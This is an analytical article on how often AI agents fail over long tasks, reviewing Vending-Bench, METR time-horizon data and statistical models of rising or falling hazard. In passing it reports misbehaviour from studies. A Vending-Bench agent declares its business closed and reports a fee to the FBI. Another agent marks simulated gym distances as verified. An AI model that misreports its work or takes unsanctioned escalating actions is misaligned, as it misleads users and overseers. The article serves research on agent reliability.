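A well-known figure comes from *SWE-agent* (2024), a coding agent that its developers ran with GPT-4 Turbo on 2,294 software issues. An attempt to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time once one edit had failed. (A failed edit is one that an automatic check rejects as badly formed.)

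The 90.5% includes edits that failed at first and succeeded later. Together, the two figures imply that about 22% of edits failed on the first try. The same figures would result if the agent could never make 9.5% of the edits and had an 86% chance of making each of the others on every try, whatever the context contained. Yang's model of repeated attempts has the same ambiguity.

Other counts suggest that difficulty explains the failures, but they are not conclusive. Failed edits occurred in 52% of all runs but in 40% of the runs that resolved their issue. After one or more failed edits in a row, the agent recovered 59% of the time overall and 77% of the time in resolved runs. Hard issues could have caused both the failed edits and the unresolved outcomes, or the failed edits could have kept the agent from resolving the issue.

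More recent work has the same limitation. In *FC-SWE* (2026), a small coding model trained to use its failed attempts solved 41.7% of 500 tasks at the first attempt and 19.0% of the remainder at the second. Before that training, it recovered from only 11.6% of its failures. The trained model also solves more tasks at the first attempt, so the ones left over are probably harder. Recovery therefore depends on the model as well as on the task.

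Researchers can avoid the problem of difficulty by causing the failure themselves. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) introduced a tool fault that lasted two calls. Only 10 of 816 runs gave up on the task, 9 with a model called Terra and 1 with Kimi. All ten returned no code and failed. The brief fault thus rarely made these agents stop, though the count leaves out any subtler harm to the runs that continued.

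### A vending business that breaks down

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine for up to 2,000 messages, with five runs per model. The software showed the agent only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, so the context stopped growing once it reached that length. For five of the nine models, the table gives the average day on which the context filled and the average day on which sales stopped.

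| Model | Context full | Sales stop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Day 51 | Day 102 |
| GPT-4o | Day 50 | Day 65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Day 9 | Day 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Day 32 | Day 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Day 111 | Day 25 |

Across all nine models, the correlation between the two days is 0.167, and Backlund and Petersson conclude that a growing context cannot be the only explanation for the breakdowns. The low correlation is weak support for this conclusion, because it would be 0.81 without one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro. The higher figure would not show that a full context causes breakdowns either, because a model that sends many messages per simulated day fills its context after fewer days and may also get into trouble after fewer days.

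The timing is better evidence, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context had stopped growing. Further growth therefore cannot have caused its later breakdowns. The amount of text in the context may still matter. Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of history, and the agents with more history did worse, though each setting again had only five runs.

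The records of individual runs suggest that false beliefs cause the failures. Typically, a supplier's email gives a delivery date, and the agent assumes on the morning of that date that the goods have already arrived. When restocking fails, it settles on a wrong explanation and acts on it. One Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent declared the business closed and then reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Damage to the environment is an unlikely explanation for such failures, since the agent could have waited a few hours and restocked. Difficulty is also unlikely, because the same model made a profit in other runs of the same simulation. The false belief in the context is the most plausible cause, but nobody removed it from a failing run to see whether the agent recovered.

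### The first fault in failed runs

The pattern is similar in the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate, where the fault behind the failure entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. This is weak evidence that the risk is highest near the start, because the annotator was told to record the earliest fault that led to the failure. If three such faults were each equally likely to fall anywhere in a run, the earliest would come at a median of 21%. Errors also make runs longer, so the first fault falls at a smaller fraction of the total.

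In 68 of the runs (72%), evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those (88%), no agent acted on the evidence. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

Having correct information somewhere in the context was evidently not enough in these runs, whereas a correct reminder before every step was enough for Serval's counter. The sample contains only failed runs, so the 88% does not measure the chance that an agent ignores contrary evidence. If agents acted on such evidence half the time and always succeeded when they did, they would still have ignored it in every failed run.

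Some failures were not caused by accumulated context in the usual sense. In 26 of 58 runs of the Magentic-One system, the model provider's content filter rejected a call and ended the agents' work. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. An estimate of the agents' hazard should treat these endings separately.

### Hazards estimated step by step

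*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* estimates a hazard directly, from 84,540 runs of eight mostly small or older models. Each agent can take one marshmallow now, which ends the run, or wait 20 steps and receive two. For agent $i$ at step $t$, the hazard $h_i(t)$ of taking the marshmallow follows a logistic regression:

$$\ln\frac{h_i(t)}{1-h_i(t)}=\alpha_t+X_i\beta.$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is a separate baseline for each step, $X_i$ describes the model and the experimental conditions, and $\beta$ contains the strengths of their effects.

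Across all models, 6.2% of agents took the marshmallow at the first step, and the hazard then averaged about 0.7% per step. Part of the drop occurs because the agents most likely to take the marshmallow leave the sample first. The hazard was nearly flat for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, peaked early for DeepSeek 3.1, and had a second peak late in the run for Llama 3.1 8B. A late peak would not show that the longer context was responsible, because the agents also receive the step number, which indicates that the larger reward is getting closer.

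The effects of the experimental conditions are easier to interpret, because the task stayed the same and the researchers set the conditions. The odds of taking the marshmallow were 8.65 times as high for agents told to act as children as for agents told to act as adults. Showing agents what their peers had just done, which added text as the run went on, had no detectable effect (the odds ratio was 0.99 for agents who were not shown this, compared with agents who were). The largest differences in hazard therefore came from instructions that were in the context from the first step.

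## What run data reveal about an agent's hazard rate

The main evidence in a debate about agents' hazard rates now comes from runs that METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, recorded for another purpose. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compared AI agents with skilled people on the same software tasks. It defined an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in human working time, at which the agent succeeds in half of its runs. The current task suite has 228 tasks, which take people between about a second and 30 hours. Each AI model typically attempts each task eight times, and each run either passes or fails.

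Success falls as tasks get longer, so a plot of success against the time a human needs for the task looks like a survival function. Human time has an advantage over step count as a measure of length, because an agent's errors don't increase it. But METR's data do not show when a run went wrong, so an analyst has to infer the hazard by comparing different tasks, some short and some long. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* recorded the step at which each agent took the reward, so it could estimate a hazard at each step.

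### A half-life for each agent

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate per minute of human time. Its 50% horizon $T_{50}$ is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive element:

$$S(t)=2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and an agent that fails at any of them rarely recovers.

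The constant-hazard model has only one parameter, so it makes a testable prediction that the 80% horizon is $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5=0.32$ times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Across AI models, however, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, rather than the predicted 3.1 times.

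People's results departed further from the constant-hazard model. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard predicts 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the figures might combine people of different ability.

### The Weibull shape parameter

Hamilton (2026) replaced the constant hazard with one that can rise or fall. In the Weibull model,

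$$S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^k},\qquad h(t)=\frac{k}{s}\left(\frac{t}{s}\right)^{k-1}.$$

The scale $s$ determines how long agents last overall, and the shape $k$ determines whether the hazard falls over time ($k<1$), stays constant ($k=1$) or rises ($k>1$). The table compares four shapes, all with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Shape $k$ | Hazard when time doubles | Success at 6 minutes | Success at 4 hours | 99% horizon |
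|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | Falls by 35% | 74% | 31% | 0.04 seconds |
| 0.6 | Falls by 24% | 84% | 20% | 3 seconds |
| 1 | Unchanged | 93% | 6% | 52 seconds |
| 2 | Doubles | 99% | 0.002% | 7 minutes |

Hamilton found $k$ below 1 for every AI model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Hamilton read this as a sign that agents become less likely to fail the longer they have survived, and that this effect is much stronger in people. Stronger AI models had a lower hazard overall, but $k$ showed no clear trend with model strength.

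In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because $k$ was significantly below 1 for every AI model. The better fit alone did not persuade Ord, since a model with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

The Weibull curve has a close rival in METR's own log-logistic curve,

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^\beta},$$

where $h$ is now the 50% horizon and $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls. Hamilton found that each curve fitted better for seven AI models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested the curves on families of tasks left out of the fitting, and the two again did about equally well. Yet they disagree greatly about high reliability. According to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the log-logistic one. Hamilton estimates that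 telling them apart at failure rates near 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

### How constant hazards can look like a falling one

A fitted $k$ below 1 does not show that the hazard falls during any task. Suppose that half of the tasks at every length have a hazard of 0.1 per minute and half have a hazard of 0.01, and that both hazards are constant. The pooled success rate and the hazard calculated from it are

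$$S(t)=\tfrac12e^{-0.1t}+\tfrac12e^{-0.01t},\qquad h(t)=\frac{0.05\,e^{-0.1t}+0.005\,e^{-0.01t}}{S(t)}.$$

| Minutes | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Pooled success | Hard tasks' share of successes | Pooled hazard per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0.055 |
| 10 | 37% | 90% | 64% | 29% | 0.036 |
| 20 | 14% | 82% | 48% | 14% | 0.023 |
| 40 | 2% | 67% | 34% | 3% | 0.012 |
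| 60 | 0.2% | 55% | 28% | 0.4% | 0.010 |

The pooled hazard falls by four-fifths although no task's hazard changes. Runs on hard tasks fail first, so a growing share of the remaining runs are on easy tasks. Statisticians call these hidden differences between tasks frailty. The same selection lowered the effective failure rate in the two-pump vessel.

A Weibull curve that matches the pooled success rates at 5 and 60 minutes has $k=0.66$, which is within Hamilton's range for leading AI models. The human curve combines people of different ability as well as tasks of different difficulty. This could help explain why its $k$ is lower still, even if people have no special talent for recovery. Ord warned of this problem in a footnote to the 2025 paper, but the 2026 post doesn't discuss it.

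Two other features of the data probably lower $k$. METR estimates that a single person's time on a task is within a factor of about three of the task's true length in 80% of cases. Such errors make some short tasks look long and some long tasks look short, which flattens the success curve. AI models also occasionally fail trivial tasks, and in a fitted curve these failures look like a high hazard at the start.

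### How much tasks differ

The size of this effect depends on how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Moss tried to measure this variation directly in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), using a statistical model like those used to score school exams. The model gave each task its own difficulty, which depended partly on how long the task takes humans and partly on chance. A sizable share of tasks were as hard for AI models as typical tasks 22 times as long.

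An 80% horizon depends heavily on how the task is defined. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but only 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random, because a few very hard tasks pull the average success rate down. A statistician who works with METR agreed that the random task is the right definition, but found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The results probably disagree because some tasks have only an estimated human time. Moss's model counts errors in those estimates as differences in difficulty, so it may exaggerate the differences.

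Repeated runs give evidence that does not depend on how long tasks take humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that for 83% of pairs of model and task, all the runs ended the same way. The figure would be about 60% if runs were independent and success depended only on the task's length.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in other collections of runs, where only 22% to 41% of the combinations of AI model and task had both a success and a failure. The paper studies programs that watch a run and predict whether it will fail. The usual score for such a program is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing scores 0.5.

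A health measure that predicts failure across a whole benchmark may contain little information about the state of a particular run. In one example, an agent solved one task in nine of ten runs and another in one of ten. A predictor given only these two rates scores 0.90 on all 20 runs together, but 0.5 on the runs of either task alone. On a full benchmark, a predictor based only on difficulty reached 0.945. When comparing runs of the same task, programs given the early part of a run scored 0.50 to 0.55, though their scores improved later in the run.

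### What two runs of the same task reveal

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses the agreement between runs to separate the hazard within a task from the differences between tasks.

1. **Give each task a hidden difficulty.** Let $Z$ be the task's frailty. The chance of success on a task of length $t$ is $p=e^{-Z(t/s)^k}$. The shape $k$ now describes individual tasks, not the pooled curve.

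2. **Average over the tasks.** This gives the success curve that METR observes. If it is log-logistic with slope $\beta$, any $k$ of at least $\beta$ can produce exactly the same curve, given a suitable distribution of frailty. When $\beta$ is below 1, the hazard within a task could be falling, constant or rising. More data on single runs would not help, because the three cases predict identical success rates.

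3. **Run each task twice.** If the runs are independent given the task, the chance that both succeed is
$$p^2=e^{-2Z(t/s)^k}=e^{-Z\left(2^{1/k}t/s\right)^k}.$$
This equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task of the same frailty that is $2^{1/k}$ times as long.

4. **Average again.** If $m_2(t)$ is the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed, then
$$m_2(t)=S\left(2^{1/k}\,t\right).$$
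The two curves $m_2$ and $S$ can both be estimated from the data, and the distance between them gives $k$.

In the mixture above, two runs of a 20-minute task both succeed 34% of the time, which is also the success rate for a single run of a 40-minute task. The two rates are exactly equal because the hazards are constant.

Step 2 also gives a quick check on published horizons, because the slope $\beta$ is at most 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues reported ratios between a quarter and a sixth, which correspond to slopes between 1 and 0.77. All of these slopes are compatible with a constant or rising hazard, and those below 1 are also compatible with a falling one.

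The next table uses Zhao's example of a curve with $\beta=0.8$ and sets the 50% horizon to one hour.

| Shape $k$ within tasks | Hazard within tasks | Two runs of a one-hour task both succeed | Length at which one run has the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falling | 33% | 143 minutes |
| 1 | Constant | 36% | 120 minutes |
| 2 | Rising | 43% | 85 minutes |

A rising hazard makes runs of the same task agree more. It makes success on tasks of a given frailty drop steeply with length, so the pooled curve can decline slowly only if tasks differ greatly in frailty. The agent then nearly always solves some tasks and nearly never solves others. The differences in the table are small, however, so estimating $k$ takes many tasks.

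Zhao also shows that we can draw conclusions about whether the hazard rises or falls without relying on the Weibull formula. If the average hazard up to time $t$ never increases with $t$, the length in the last column must be at least 120 minutes. A shorter length is evidence that the hazard rises at some point.

### The reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao applied the method to METR's two public releases. The older one has 170 tasks and the newer one 228, but 155 tasks appear in both, so the newer release is not an independent test. Zhao called an AI model "frontier" if its 50% horizon was at least 100 minutes. Five models met this threshold in the older release and ten in the newer.

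Runs launched together might fail together, for instance from a fault in shared computers. That would raise the agreement between runs and create a false impression of a rising hazard. Zhao therefore repeated the comparison using only runs from different batches, at least an hour apart. The table gives the results, converted from $1/k$ to $k$, for every frontier model with enough such runs.

| Release | AI model | Shape $k$ | 95% interval |
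|---|---|---|---|
| Older | o4-mini | 2.7 | 1.31–5.1 |
| Older | o3 | 2.6 | 1.31–5.8 |
| Older | GPT-5 | 3.3 | 1.87–8.1 |
| Older | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.27–6.2 |
| Older | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 4.1 | 1.64–33 |
| Newer | Claude 4 Opus | 1.5 | 0.84–2.7 |
| Newer | o3 | 2.2 | 1.14–4.7 |
| Newer | GPT-5 | 2.2 | 1.22–4.4 |
| Newer | GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.9 | 1.04–3.7 |
| Newer | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.8 | 0.95–3.6 |

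All five intervals in the older release and three of the five in the newer one lie above 1, which points to a rising hazard. Zhao also calculated more than 600 intervals for other AI models and other selections of the data, and none lay entirely below 1, so nothing in the reanalysis supports a falling hazard. However, these intervals reuse the same runs, and many are wide enough to include values below 1, which would mean a falling hazard.

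Zhao also cites a preprint by Merlet Echavarría that measured how much shorter the 50% horizon becomes if four runs must all succeed. It was about 2.3 times shorter in the older release and 2.4 times shorter in the newer one. Under Zhao's model, a constant hazard would make it four times shorter, and the observed figures correspond to a $k$ of about 1.6. The preprint applies a different calculation to the same runs, so it supports the arithmetic more than the conclusion.

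### Objections to a rising hazard

The result depends on how METR obtained the human times. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks have a time estimated by an expert instead of one measured from people who completed the task. Using all pairs of runs in the newer release, Zhao found intervals above 1 for nine of the ten frontier models. No model had an interval above 1 when Zhao used only the human-timed tasks (ten models) or only the estimated tasks (six models). In the older release, three of five still had intervals above 1 with only the human-timed tasks.

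Smaller samples give wider intervals, which may explain part of this, but the estimates also moved. In the newer release, the median across all the AI models corresponds to a $k$ of 1.5 for all tasks, 1.3 for human-timed tasks and 1.02 for estimated ones. The combined figure is higher than either separate figure, so mixing the two kinds of task may create some of the apparent rise. The comparison is imperfect because fewer AI models had enough estimated tasks. Zhao shows that a task mix that changes with task length can bias the result in either direction. Ordinary errors in human times, by contrast, would make the hazard look less steep than it is.

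Correlation between runs can also bias the estimate of $k$. In one of Zhao's examples, a correlation of 0.1 between runs of the same task raises the estimate from a true value of 2 to 2.7. Zhao found no sign of extra correlation within batches, but the test would detect a correlation of 0.1 only 5% to 13% of the time. Comparing different batches avoids correlation within a batch, but it does not help if METR reran some tasks because of how earlier runs had ended, or if faults lasted across batches.

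The most basic objection to reading $k$ as a measure of how the hazard changes during a run is that this assumes a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that goes on for another hour. METR never observed the same task at two lengths, so its data provide no test of this assumption. If two-hour tasks require harder ideas than one-hour tasks, $k$ can exceed 1 even though an agent is no more likely to fail late in a run than early.

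Nguyen and Fithian estimated that a task's difficulty for AI models barely increases as the time it takes humans goes from 2 to 30 minutes, then climbs. Moss had judged the relationship close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If Nguyen and Fithian are right, raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The success curve would also be nearly flat up to half an hour and steeper afterwards, whatever happened within each run.

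In a 2026 preprint that Zhao discusses, Mahendrakar argues that constant hazards, step-by-step degradation and the log-logistic curve are compatible because they describe the same data at different levels. For example, a benchmark can follow a log-logistic curve even if each task in it has a constant hazard. The choice between these models hardly affects the trend in 50% horizons, but it affects every forecast of high reliability. Mahendrakar recommends publishing each task's success rate over repeated attempts, which Zhao's method needs.

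### The same task at several lengths

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, comes closer to observing one task at several lengths. Mittal tested nine AI models, mostly small or older, on artificial tasks of up to 32 steps. In one task, the agent followed a hidden chain of links and learned each link only by inspecting the one before. A 16-link chain resembles an extended 8-link chain much more closely than one programming task resembles another.

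| AI model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links | 16 links predicted from 8 by a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0 | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |

For the first three, success fell faster than a constant hazard predicts. GPT-4o-mini's success also fell most steeply early, between 4 and 8 links. These results suggest a rising hazard, but they are noisy. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 7% of 4-link chains and 33% of 16-link chains. No hazard rate can explain that increase if the longer task continues the shorter one.

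Mittal reports that a constant success rate per step gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of AI model and task. Mittal also cites a fall in accuracy per step, from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, as evidence that the hazard rises within runs. But accuracy would have fallen even with a constant hazard, because it includes steps taken after an error and the agents rarely recovered. The hazard is calculated only from runs that have not yet failed.

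The projections in the same paper seem to show the effect of mixing again. Mittal gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success at 8 steps and 24% at 100. If every step had a reliability of 0.61, success would be 2% at 8 steps and almost zero at 100. The projections probably average over AI models and tasks with different reliabilities, so the most reliable ones account for most of the success at long lengths.

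### An experiment that could decide

Zhao proposes cutting the same task at several lengths, running each version many times and planting errors. For example, researchers could take a two-hour programming task and define a test for the work due after 30, 60 and 120 minutes. Every run would start from the beginning. Researchers could use the success rates to estimate the hazard for that one task, without assuming anything about how other tasks differ.

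A further comparison would distinguish a run that deteriorates from a task that gets harder. It could use a fresh agent that starts at the 60-minute point with correct work already in place and a short context.

| Explanation | Success on one task when its length doubles | Fresh agent in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, but tasks differ | Squared | Same hazard as an agent that did the first half |
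| The later part is harder | Falls faster than squared | Same high hazard as an agent that did the first half |
| Errors or a long context raise the hazard | Falls faster than squared | Lower hazard than an agent that did the first half |

Planting errors would then separate the two explanations in the last row. Researchers could give some agents a long, correct history and others an equally long history containing a mistake, as Sinha and colleagues did with additions. They would also need to record whether the agent corrects the mistake, which that study's accuracy measure did not capture. If agents correct it and then fail no more often than before, errors matter only while they remain uncorrected. If the failure rate stays high after the correction, the history itself has an effect.

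The main obstacle is the small number of runs. Suppose an agent completes the 30-minute version of a task 80% of the time. At 60 minutes, its success rate would be 64% under a constant hazard and 41% under a hazard with $k=2$. Distinguishing these two hazards for a single task would take more than 100 runs at each length, and METR usually does eight. Fewer runs per task would be enough if researchers combined results from many tasks, comparing each task only with itself.

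The tasks would also have to be long enough for strong agents to fail, because an agent that passes almost every run leaves too few failures to estimate how its hazard changes. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described the newer set of tasks as nearly saturated, and the last AI model METR added to the time-horizon plot was Claude Mythos, in May.
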